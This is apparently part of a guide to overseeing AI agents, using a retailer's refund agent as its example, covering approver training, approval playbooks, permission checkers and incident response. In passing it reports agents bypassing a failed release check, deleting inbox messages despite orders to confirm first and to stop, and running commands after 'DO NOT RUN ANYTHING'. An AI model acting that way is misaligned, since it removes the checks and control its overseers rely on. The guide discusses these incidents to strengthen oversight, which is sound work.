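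Incident leads usually know the systems already, but they need to learn how an agent differs from an ordinary program. For example, pausing an agent may leave its login credentials valid for somebody else to use. Most of their preparation is drills, which belong with the incident playbook. The auditor should take the approver's course, because judging whether a refund was rightly approved requires knowing how to work one out. Everyday users need the core training and some practice giving the agent the facts of a case.

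### Experience of failure compared with warnings

Most courses warn people that the system can make mistakes. Psychologists in Berlin have tested whether letting trainees experience those mistakes helps more.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. In training, some of them saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told it might fail. Those who had seen the failures later checked the aid's diagnoses against more of the relevant readings. Seeing the failures reduced complacency, meaning insufficient checking, but might not remove it completely.

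More checking does not always catch more errors, and the extra checking was also selective. In an exploratory analysis the group reported in 2006, people who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses had learned to doubt its diagnoses but still relied on its alarm. They were no more watchful while it was reporting no fault.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), then tested the opposite failure. They had 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. All the students first learned to find and repair faults by hand, and were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten training faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had missed.

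When the aid first missed a fault in the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only received a warning failed to react before the system reached an extremely critical state. Among those who had experienced missed faults in training, 18% failed. At the second missed fault, the rates were nearly equal, at 22% for the warned group and 18% for the other. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others learned in training, but by then the simulated crew had already been in danger.

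The last fault of the test came with a wrong diagnosis, a kind of failure neither group had trained for. About 74% of participants ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Experiencing missed alarms had not made people more critical of diagnoses, so a course has to include each kind of failure that matters. For staff who supervise the refund agent, that means practising with both wrong amounts and suspicious cases the agent never sends to the approver.

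*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the largest of these experiments, with 88 engineering students. After about four hours of practice, each student had to pass a 45-minute test of finding and repairing faults by hand. The students were then warned to cross-check every diagnosis the aid gave. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 9 of the 44 students who had not seen the earlier error followed it (20%), compared with 2 of the 44 who had (5%).

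This time the early and later failures were the same type, which probably explains why experience helped. The benefit also lasted for the whole session. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early failure gradually regained their trust in the aid but still checked about 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others. Two hours is too short to tell whether the habit would last through six months of approving refunds.

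The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. The spacecraft experiments are consistent with this if training reduces the bias without eliminating it. Two students still followed the wrong advice after they had passed a test, heard a warning and seen the aid fail. Exposure to failure seems worth the few hours it takes, as long as the company does not count on it to catch every bad refund.

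### Experiments with AI advice and AI agents

Recent experiments with AI mostly compare people who already differ in expertise, rather than testing the effects of training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of those cases wrong.

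*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found, in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, that more senior residents were much less prone to automation bias. Their odds of it were about one-eleventh of the juniors', though the small sample makes the exact figure unreliable.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experts had a smaller advantage. When an AI system gave a wrong label without explanation, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and lay participants 76%. When the only explanation was written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is a reason to train approvers on proposals with fluent justifications, which they will see at work.

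Dissanayake and colleagues ran the closest thing to a training experiment with agents. Their participants fixed more silent defects in the second round, after seeing their results from the first. The researchers randomly assigned tasks to rounds, so easier tasks are not an obvious explanation, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of feedback and practice.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface rather than a training method. The interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A training department that measured only speed and confidence would have concluded that the change worked.

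No experiment appears to have randomly assigned agent supervisors to receive or go without failure-exposure training, then counted the errors each group caught in real work months later. The case for this training currently rests on studies with student volunteers and simulated spacecraft. A large retailer could help test the training by giving it to half its approvers a month before the other half and comparing the errors the two groups miss.

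### Three kinds of exercise

Mitchell and colleagues recommend three kinds of exercise for people who oversee agents, drawn from earlier research on automation and human attention. They call on others to design and evaluate such measures for agents.

The first is regular practice of the underlying task without AI. An approver who has not calculated a refund unaided in a year will have trouble noticing that $140 should have been $114. IMDA adds that agents are taking over the entry-level work that used to teach new staff the job. It advises companies to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough training and work to maintain those skills.

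Real cases are better for this than a workbook. Each month, the retailer could send each approver a dozen randomly chosen refunds that the agent hasn't processed. At ten minutes each, they take two hours, or a little over 1% of a full-time month, and the customers still get their refunds. The agent can then process the same cases in a test copy to show the approver where its decisions differ from theirs. New clerks who have never handled refunds need much more of this practice before they approve anything.

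The second kind of training teaches people to evaluate the agent's output critically. Trainees learn which errors to expect, how to tell a fluent answer from a correct one, and how to weigh a claim against outside evidence. It helps to have approvers write down their own figure before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building this step into the software because it stops people from anchoring on the first number they see, but a trainer can do the same with paper and a covered screen.

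The third kind of training teaches people to notice when their own attention is failing. The eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues show why this is needed. Six had not checked all the relevant readings. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly say what they had seen. Three reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. The researchers describe this as looking but not seeing, and a log of mouse clicks would not reveal it.

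People are poor judges of their own attention, however. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had missed defects in the code usually felt sure of it. Approvers therefore need a test of their attention as well as advice to take a break when they feel tired. In training, the screen can go blank after a decision, and the trainee can try to recall the date and amount of the customer's last refund. If they cannot answer seconds after opening the payment history, they learn something about their own attention that a lecture would not have taught them.

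### An illustrative programme for an approver

The following programme is an illustration, and no research establishes its hours or pass marks. It assumes that the trainee is a clerk who already handles refunds, and that reviewing a case someone else has handled takes seven minutes. A company whose agent moves larger sums should require more hours and higher pass marks.

| Stage | Hours | Exercise | Pass criterion |
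|---|---|---|---|
| Common core | 3 | Permissions, failure cases, notes that contradict the log, stopping a test copy | Stops the test agent within 30 seconds, three times out of three |
| Refunds by hand | 4 | 24 closed cases without the agent's proposal | Gets at least 22 amounts right and finds every duplicate |
| Failure exposure | 5 | 32 cases with the agent's proposal, 8 of them wrong; the trainer gives the answer after each | No pass mark; for each miss, the trainee names the record that would have exposed it |
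| Attention | 1 | The screen goes blank after some decisions | No pass mark; the trainee compares what they recall with the record |
| Test | 6 | 48 new cases over two mornings, 12 of them wrong, without feedback | Catches at least 11 of the 12 and refuses no more than 2 of the 36 sound ones |
| Shadowing | 4 | Writes down a decision on live cases before hearing the qualified approver's | Can explain every disagreement from the records |
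| Supervised practice | 12 | About 100 live refunds, which a colleague checks before payment | Opens the payment history every time; the colleague has to stop no payment in the last 50 |

The programme takes 35 hours of the trainee's time and about 16 hours of a qualified approver's. Trainees process refunds by hand before they do any work with the agent, so that they have their own standard when they first see its proposals.

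The eight wrong cases in the exposure stage should include two of each type of failure: the agent matches the wrong order, repeats an earlier refund, misapplies the policy, or reports a check it did not carry out. Trainees get feedback immediately because they do not experience a failure unless they discover the mistake. The test contains three cases of each type, and the limit on refusing sound refunds stops trainees from passing by rejecting everything that looks odd.

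Even this test lets some weak candidates through. An approver who catches four out of five wrong refunds on average has about a 27% chance of catching at least 11 of 12, and about a 47% chance of passing within two attempts. A very good approver who catches 95% still has a 12% chance of failing the first time. The retailer should limit the number of retakes, use new cases each time, and have anyone who passes start work under supervision.

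The test is also easier than the job in one respect, because a quarter of its cases are wrong and trainees soon start to expect errors. If only one refund in fifty is wrong at work, an approver can go a whole morning without seeing an error, and their attention is likely to fade.

### From shadowing to full authority

Shadowing works only if trainees have to commit to their own decision before they see the expert's. A trainee who just watches an expert approve refunds for four hours will agree with nearly everything, and may mistake that agreement for the ability to do the job. Writing the decision down first shows whether the trainee would have noticed what the expert noticed.

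In supervised practice, the trainee decides each case and a qualified colleague checks the decision before the refund is paid. This shows how the trainee copes with the real queue, but it may reveal little about whether they catch errors. If one refund in fifty is wrong, 100 refunds contain two errors on average, and there is a 13% chance that they contain none. A clean record may therefore mean only that there were no errors to catch. The colleague should also check how the trainee reached each decision, including whether they opened the payment history and understood it.

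After that, the approver might work alone on refunds between $200 and $500 for a month, while larger ones go to somebody more experienced. The auditor then reads a sample of the month's approvals before the agent owner grants full approval authority. From their first day, trainees should have full authority to stop the agent, since a mistaken pause does little harm.

A small team may find this slow. If it receives thirty large refunds a day, 100 supervised cases would take up its whole queue for more than three days. It could use closed cases for part of the practice, but should keep some live ones, because people behave differently when a customer is waiting for the money.

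Many companies record none of this and count completed courses instead. A completion record shows at most that somebody attended. Even a practical test can mislead. All the students in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues had passed one, yet some still followed the aid's wrong advice. The test measured whether they could diagnose a fault by themselves, but it didn't cover whether they would doubt a machine that had just been right several times in a row, which the job also required.

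### Remote staff for driverless cars

Remote staff for driverless cars do work comparable to supervising AI agents, in a regulated industry. A remote driver steers and brakes the car, while a remote assistant advises the car's software, for example when roadworks block its lane. California changed its rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026. According to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026), these were the most significant changes since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

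The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* summarises the rules, which set standards for remote operations staff, including licensing qualifications and permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Assistants therefore need training even though they never drive the vehicles. The refund agent's monitor is in a similar position, because a monitor who never changes a refund can still let a bad pattern continue.

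Refund approvers have no equivalent of a driving licence, which is evidence from outside the company that somebody can do the underlying task. No public authority examines them, so the retailer writes the test, marks it and decides who passes, often while it is short of approvers. The auditor should mark the test instead, or at least choose the cases, so that the head of customer service cannot lower the standard in a busy month.

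When public safety requires it, the department can also limit how many cars a company operates, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. A retailer with too few qualified approvers can similarly limit the agent to certain products or fewer refunds an hour until more people have passed. That is better than qualifying people early to keep up with a growing queue. California also requires companies to report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. A refund desk could use similar records, such as payments that somebody stopped at the last moment, as realistic cases in the next course.

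The comparison helps more with a programme's structure than with its length. Most adults who apply to assist driverless cars have driven for years, and some of the decisions they make on the job cannot wait, while a refund approver may be new to the work but can usually take another ten minutes to decide. The retailer therefore has to set its own training hours and refresher intervals, and adjust them to the errors its approvers miss.

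### When to retrain

An agent may change several times between annual refresher courses. IMDA advises companies to decide in advance which events call for a review of the agent, including new models or tools, changes in the business, worse performance and new regulation. Companies can use the same events to decide when to retrain the staff who supervise the agent.

| Trigger | Example | Retraining |
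|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind the refund agent | New failure cases from the new model, then a short test |
| New tool or permission | The agent can now issue store credit | The core lesson on what it can touch; practice with store credit |
| More autonomy | The limit rises from $200 to $400 | A monitor's exercise on the refunds that people no longer see |
| Change in the business | The retailer starts to sell furniture | Furniture refunds by hand before approving any |
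| New law or policy | The returns period changes from 30 to 60 days | Cases on both sides of the new deadline |
| Weaker supervision | An approver misses planted errors during live work | A break or other duties, then exposure to the type of error missed |
| Long absence | An approver returns after six months | Refunds by hand and supervised practice |

A change of model needs particular care because approvers have learned to look for the old model's mistakes. If the old model often confused order numbers, they check order numbers, but the new one may get these right and misread the returns policy. In the spacecraft experiments, people who had practised with one kind of failure were no better prepared for another. Before the change, the agent owner can run the new model on a few hundred closed refunds, collect its errors and turn them into exercises. If the errors are the same as before,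 a short briefing may be enough.

IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as a refined prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. Training can follow the same pattern, because staff won't take a course seriously if they have to repeat it after every change of wording. After a major change, approvers should requalify before the new version handles live refunds. If that is impossible, the retailer can send every refund to a person for the first week, or keep the old model running until enough approvers have requalified.

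Changes on the human side are easier to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts also rely too much on AI when they work just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent in an unfamiliar language. An approver who has judged coffee-machine refunds for ten years may be no better than a beginner at judging damage to a sofa. The retailer should record which kinds of refund each person is qualified to approve, and send the rest to someone who is qualified to judge them.

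## Writing the playbook for routine decisions

A playbook for routine decisions states who may approve a $1,400 refund, how long the refund can wait, and what happens if the approver has gone home. Training can teach an approver to work out what a customer is owed, but someone has to settle these other questions in advance. Otherwise, each clerk will answer them differently, usually while a customer is waiting. Each page of the playbook is short and covers one decision.

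### The parts of a page

A playbook page starts with its trigger, the event that calls for it. The trigger should be something software can detect, such as a refund over $200. "A suspicious refund" is a poor trigger because the clerk would have to judge the case before knowing whether the page applies. The page then lists the role responsible, the information that person should check and the choices they have. It also needs a time limit, a contact for cases they cannot decide, a short list of what to record, and a rule for what happens if nobody answers.

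The retailer's page for large refunds might look like this. The amounts and times are illustrative.

| Part | Refunds over $200 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent proposes a refund that would bring the total repaid on one order above $200 |
| Responsible role | Up to $1,000: one approver who did not handle the case (up to $500 in an approver's first month). From $1,000 to $2,500: two approvers, who decide separately. Above $2,500: the same two, but the accounts team pays by hand because the agent cannot |
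| Information to check | Price paid; earlier refunds in the payment history; the returns policy on the date of purchase; evidence of the fault; the card that will receive the money. The agent's note does not count as evidence |
| Permitted choices | Pay; pay a different amount; refuse; ask the customer for evidence; escalate. The approver may also pause the agent at any time |
| Time limit | Four working hours; after two, the system alerts the senior approver |
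| Escalation contact | Unclear policy: the senior approver on duty. Several similar claims: the monitor |
| Record | The approver's own figure, the decision and the final amount. Above $1,000, also one sentence of reasons, whether the answer is yes or no |
| If nobody answers | The payment stays on hold, and the agent tells the customer when to expect a decision. Silence never counts as approval |

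The trigger counts the total refunded on an order because an agent with a $200 limit could otherwise pay $300 as two refunds of $150. Agents sometimes work around obstacles in this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an agent whose software release failed a check and which then tried again with an option that skipped the check.

The retailer also has to build the limits into its payment system, because the agent may not follow instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when told to.

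Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses secure hardware to enforce limits on its payroll agent, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before the agent starts each month, the human resources director issues a new authorisation stating which employee records it may use and the most it may transfer. The hardware checks every action against that authorisation and blocks any that fall outside it. A refund desk probably doesn't need special hardware, but it could make its authorisations expire monthly too, so that somebody has to review the limits.

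### Sorting actions by risk

Only some of the agent's actions need an approval page. To find out which, the agent owner lists everything the agent can do and sorts it into four groups.

| Group | Refund agent's actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs freely | Looking up an order; drafting an email; adding a note to a case | Changes nothing, or a clerk can undo it in seconds |
| Sampled afterwards | Refunds up to $200 to the original card; standard emails to customers | Hard to take back, but each mistake is small |
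| Needs approval | Refunds over $200; any refund to a different card; a customer's third refund in 30 days | Large or unusual |
| Forbidden | Changing bank details; deleting logs; raising its own limit | Could cause large losses or hide them, and the job doesn't require it |

Most cases can be sorted by their stakes and reversibility. According to IMDA, the business automation company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by these two criteria and by whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now go through without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

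Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, which is debatable. If a password is reset for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but the impostor may already have read what was in the account. The owner should therefore ask both whether an action can be reversed and what could happen before anyone notices the mistake.

Unusual actions are harder to list because what counts as unusual depends on the case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, reversibility and likelihood of harm. Unusualness bears on the last of these, since an unusual action is more likely to be a mistake. IMDA gives the example of a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median. For refunds, the retailer could require approval when an amount is more than twice the median for that product, even if it is under $200. It would have to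 adjust that multiple after a few weeks, because a rule that flags a third of all refunds is no longer limited to unusual ones.

If the three criteria put a decision in different groups, the stricter group is safer. A $40 refund to a card the customer has never used has low stakes, but a thief might request one to test whether the agent will pay.

### Tencent's permissions for CodeBuddy

The coding agent CodeBuddy, whose default permissions Tencent described for IMDA, also shows how long an approval should last. Permission to edit files ends with the session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project or for that command. Before first using a newly connected external tool server, CodeBuddy asks the engineer whether to trust it. After that, rules allow a tool, forbid it or require the agent to ask.

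Permanent permission saves the most interruptions but is the riskiest. Suppose a developer has permanently allowed the agent to run a command that downloads a page of documentation. Later the agent proposes a command that begins the same way but also writes an unexpected file to the computer. A system that compared only how the commands begin would allow the second command. CodeBuddy's monitoring can treat the longer command as suspicious and require fresh approval, although Tencent does not report how often it catches such cases.

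The refund agent needs the same protection. If an approver has allowed automatic refunds for a recalled coffee machine, that permission should not cover refunding the machine to a different card, and it should end when the recall does. In the customer-support attack that the six cybersecurity agencies describe, the attacker benefits from permissions that the system checked only at start-up.

CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. In Tencent's example, it explains that a database backup command will put a compressed copy in a named folder and leave the original unchanged. The approver still has to judge whether that folder is a safe place for a copy of all the data, so a playbook page should list the questions to ask about an action's effects.

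### Choosing a form of approval

Approvers can do more than click yes or no. The times below are estimates, not measurements, for a $900 refund that takes seven minutes to review.

| Form | Cost in time | Failure it addresses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Nothing beyond the review | An action the agent has no authority to take | Easy to click without reading |
| Editing the plan | 2 to 5 minutes more | A misunderstanding that would spoil every later step | The agent may depart from the plan |
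| Written justification | 2 minutes more | A decision without a reason | People paste in stock phrases |
| Batch review | Perhaps 2 minutes less per case | Patterns that no single case reveals | One bad case can hide among good ones |
| Second approver | 7 minutes of a colleague's time, plus the wait | One person's mistake or dishonesty | Each may rely on the other |
| Own view first | 1 minute more | Anchoring on the agent's figure | Approvers may resent it |

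A yes-or-no answer is enough for a simple question, such as whether the agent may open a database. For a long task, IMDA suggests letting the person edit the agent's plan before work starts. People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often.

Batch review suits related cases. If a faulty shipment produces twenty claims, an approver who sees them together can notice that two come from the same address. Mitchell and colleagues describe an agent that completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes at once. For refunds, the agent should prepare the payments but not send them, because a review after the money has gone can't stop a wrong payment.

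A second approver helps most when neither approver knows the other's decision. If each catches 80% of wrong refunds and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. If the second approver can see that a trusted colleague has already approved the refund, together they may catch little more than 80%. The screen should therefore hide the first decision until both have answered.

For refunds, having approvers record their own view first, as they do in training, probably gives the most benefit for the effort, since a proper review already involves working out the amount. It also leaves a record of how often the approver's figure differs from the agent's. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, so the retailer should expect complaints. When approvers give written reasons, a pointed question may work better than an empty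 box. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

### Why asking about everything can reduce safety

When a person must approve every action, approval fatigue sets in. If clerks had to approve every $15 refund, the $900 one would reach them among hundreds of harmless requests. Software can handle checks that need no judgement, such as whether a refund exceeds the price paid or whether someone has already refunded the order.

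People also turn off checks that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reported that in June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts bypassed. A company that asks for too many approvals may therefore get fewer real checks than one that asks for a few.

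Yan's experiment complicates this argument. In it, 113 people without a professional software background went through a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

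The standing rules blocked excessive actions least often, about 20 percentage points less than individual approval and about 15 points less than the AI reviewer. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them.

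Individual approval can work when there are 18 requests. In Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate was lowest after fifty or more requests, and a busy refund desk would pass that number in a morning. Yan's results also suggest that only telling people to use their judgement postpones the decision. If approvers say yes to the same kind of request week after week, and an audit confirms that they were right, the owner should let the agent do it without asking. If they keep refusing it, the owner should forbid it.

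### Letting software approve

Anthropic has gone further and handed many approvals in Claude Code to an AI model. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. It automated approvals mainly because people who approve nearly everything provide little protection. The alternatives also had drawbacks, according to the March account, because a sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems, is safe but takes work to maintain, and skipping permissions altogether is usually unsafe. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to automate approvals, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for hours.

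In this "auto mode", the agent can read files and edit those in its own project without a check, because programmers can review and reverse the edits. A separate model checks riskier actions, such as running most commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

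In the experiment where paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the automatic check blocked 89% and did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

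Some of the case against relying on the check comes from Anthropic itself. In March the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic called the switch to the check "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

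The software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't work, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. Willison distrusts AI-based protections because they don't behave the same way every time, and would rather restrict what the agent can reach.

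Automatic checkers can also approve actions the user didn't authorise, a problem that matters more for refunds. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on actions that went beyond what the user was meant to have authorised. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of these actions, and more capable models did not reliably do better. In one task, the user asked for old files to be deleted without specifying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's.

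These results are consistent with Anthropic's 89%, because Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands, whereas Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong things. A bad refund usually resembles the ordinary commands, because it is a normal payment to somebody who isn't owed it.

Stating the limits helped. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence saying which files or jobs the agent could touch and who had to own them, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions, down from 67% to 92% in a repeat of the original test. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. However, the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which few company rules are.

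A checker also needs to see the records that a rule depends on. In a separate test with several models, stating the rule did not help checkers catch wrongly cancelled computing jobs, because the cancel command contained only a job number. They missed 60% of the wrong cancellations. When they could also see the earlier output showing whose job it was, they missed 4%.

The retailer should therefore write down its rules before it automates any approval. "Refund damaged goods" is too vague. A clerk or program with access to the payment history can check a rule like "Refund the price paid, once per order, to the original card, for damage reported within 60 days." Even with precise rules, the retailer should start by automating refunds it could afford to get wrong.

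### When nobody answers

Refusal by default is easiest to accept where waiting does little harm. A customer who waits until morning for a $900 refund is annoyed, but a wrong payment may be impossible to recover. The page should distinguish between holding a payment and rejecting a claim, because a customer who receives an automatic rejection may give up on money they are owed.

IMDA applies the same default to actions that no rule covers. The first time an agent tries to send a customer a gift card, it should wait until somebody has assigned gift cards to a group. The default matters most for agents that run at night with nobody to ask. When Claude Code runs without a user and reaches its limit of blocked actions, the program ends.

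Some actions can't wait. If the agent finds that a coffee machine model is catching fire and proposes emailing a warning to everyone who bought one, holding the email until Monday could lead to an injury. A person still needs to approve the warning, because a false alarm to 10,000 customers is also harmful. The playbook page for safety warnings therefore needs a shorter time limit, a second and third contact, and somebody on call at the weekend.

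### Handing over between shifts

Mitchell and colleagues recommend dividing long-running oversight among several people so that nobody works tired. But each shift change loses some of what the previous person knew. For example, an approver who noticed two odd claims from one address at 11 a.m. may have gone home by the time a third arrives at 4 p.m.

A handover note can be short, but it should list undecided refunds and their deadlines, any paused agents and the reasons for pausing them, temporary permissions and when they end, and anything that looked odd but did not justify a pause. The incoming approver reads it while the outgoing one is still there to answer questions, which takes perhaps five minutes. Temporary permissions should end with the shift unless the incoming approver renews them, just as CodeBuddy's permission to edit files ends with the session.

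Approvers should hand over unread cases as unread. Someone with twelve refunds left ten minutes before the end of a shift will be tempted to clear them, and no one can review twelve refunds properly in that time. A retailer that treats an empty queue as the sign of a good shift encourages approvers to clear cases they haven't properly reviewed.

### Revising the playbook and spotting a bad one

Changing the agent's model can make a playbook wrong even if no one edits it. The $200 limit is based on how often the agent makes mistakes, and a new model may make more mistakes or different ones. When the owner runs closed refunds through the new model to prepare training, the results will also show whether the limits still fit. If the model often misjudges damage to furniture, the owner can lower the furniture limit to $50 until it improves. Standing permissions should also lapse when the model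 changes, because people granted them for the old one.

New tools should start under tight restrictions. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents, it first limited them to its own staff and low-risk systems, and blocked the agents from connecting to external tool servers. It later widened access and used what it had learned to let agents run some commands in a sandbox, so that they needed to request approval less often. If the refund agent gains the power to issue store credit, every credit could need approval for the first month.

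Between such changes, the owner can find bad pages by checking a few records. A page that nobody has opened in three months may cover something that no longer happens, in which case the owner can delete it. But if the logs contain forty cases where staff should have used the page, they either don't know about it or find it too slow to use.

Frequent exceptions usually mean the rule doesn't fit the work. If approvers override the 60-day limit in one case out of five because furniture arrives late, the limit should run from the delivery date. The owner should ask why people make an exception before forbidding it, since they may understand the policy's purpose better than whoever wrote the page.

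Unanswered escalations are the most serious sign and the easiest to misread. When the senior approver doesn't reply, clerks learn to stop asking and decide doubtful cases alone. The number of escalations then falls, which looks like an improvement on a monthly chart. The owner should therefore track how long each escalation waited as well as how many there were, and occasionally send an unannounced test escalation to see whether anyone responds.

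## Writing and rehearsing the playbook for incidents

An incident is a failure that is still doing harm, so staff have to act before they understand it. An incident playbook is for coordinating several people over a period of hours, unlike a routine playbook page, which helps one approver decide on a refund.

Suppose the tool that looks up payment histories starts returning blank pages. The refund agent treats a blank page as proof that the customer has never had a refund, so it pays some customers twice. Each payment is under $200, so none goes to an approver. Staff have to recognise the failure, stop it, limit the damage, preserve the logs, continue the work by hand, restore the agent, notify the people affected and review what happened. Some of these stages overlap, since one person can copy logs while another phones the bank.

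### Recognising the failure

Amazon Web Services' guidance on manual fallback, *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, recommends clear triggers so that operators do not lose time debating whether a situation is serious enough. One example is an agent error rate above 50% for 15 minutes.

That trigger suits an agent that has broken down, but it would miss the duplicate refunds. Every lookup returns a page and every payment goes through, so the software records no errors. The retailer also needs triggers based on results, such as three repeat refunds within an hour or a daily total at twice the normal level. Staff should be free to declare an incident on suspicion, because no list of triggers covers every failure.

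### Choosing what to stop

| What to stop | Effect at the refund desk | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One task | The agent drops one customer's case and carries on with the rest | The fault clearly concerns a single case |
| One tool | The agent can read orders and draft emails but cannot pay | Staff know which tool is doing the harm |
| One agent | Refunds go out only by hand | The harm continues and nobody knows why |
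| All agents | The refund, stock and email agents all stop | They share a faulty tool, model or login, or pass work to one another |

*When the Playbook Breaks*, by four consultants at Deloitte Italy (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), recommends preparing several levels of containment for each system. A company that can cut an agent off from one tool within minutes may not have to shut down a whole service.

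However, a clerk who notices the duplicates should not have to choose a level. The clerk stops the whole refund agent, because too narrow a stop would let the duplicates continue. The incident lead then narrows or widens the stop. The playbook should list any agents that should not be stopped entirely as a first step, such as one that sends out safety warnings.

A stop can fail even when the stop button works. The agent may have handed twenty payments to the bank, which will send them anyway. It may have paid a customer but not yet marked the case as closed, so the next run would pay the customer again. Its login credentials may still be valid, and another copy of the agent may be using them. A scheduler may also restart the agent on the hour.

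Telling the agent to stop is weaker still. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the software founder Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A proper stop works from outside the agent, by ending its process and withdrawing its access. Whoever presses the button should then spend a few minutes watching the payment log for new payments.

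### Limiting the damage and preserving the logs

Stopping an agent does not undo the actions it has already taken. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) described an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user, and could not reverse the change. The refund team should therefore start by sorting the agent's recent actions into those the team can still cancel, those it can correct and those it can only make up for. Payments in the bank's queue come first because they may become impossible to recall within the hour.

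The team also has to check for damage it doesn't yet know about. Meghnagi and colleagues advise asking what the agent could have reached, including which documents it could read, which tools it could use and which other systems relied on its output. For example, if the stock system records every refund as a returned item, it may now list coffee machines that customers still have.

Somebody should copy the logs before anyone restarts the agent or edits its instructions. Meghnagi and colleagues list the minimum to keep: prompts, outputs, tool calls, searches, and the identity of the user or system behind each interaction. They advise restricting access to these logs and limiting how long the company keeps them, because the logs contain personal data. The retailer should also record which model version was running.

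A log of payments alone would show that the agent sent $120 twice. The blank page explains why, so the log also has to include what each tool returned. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) makes the more general point that an investigation of an agent failure must reconstruct the context the agent was working from as well as the state of the system.

### Why an agent incident differs from an ordinary outage

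When ordinary software fails, an engineer can often reproduce the failure by repeating the input, then test a fix. But an agent that failed once may handle the same input correctly the next time. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore expect investigators to rely mainly on reconstructing events from the logs.

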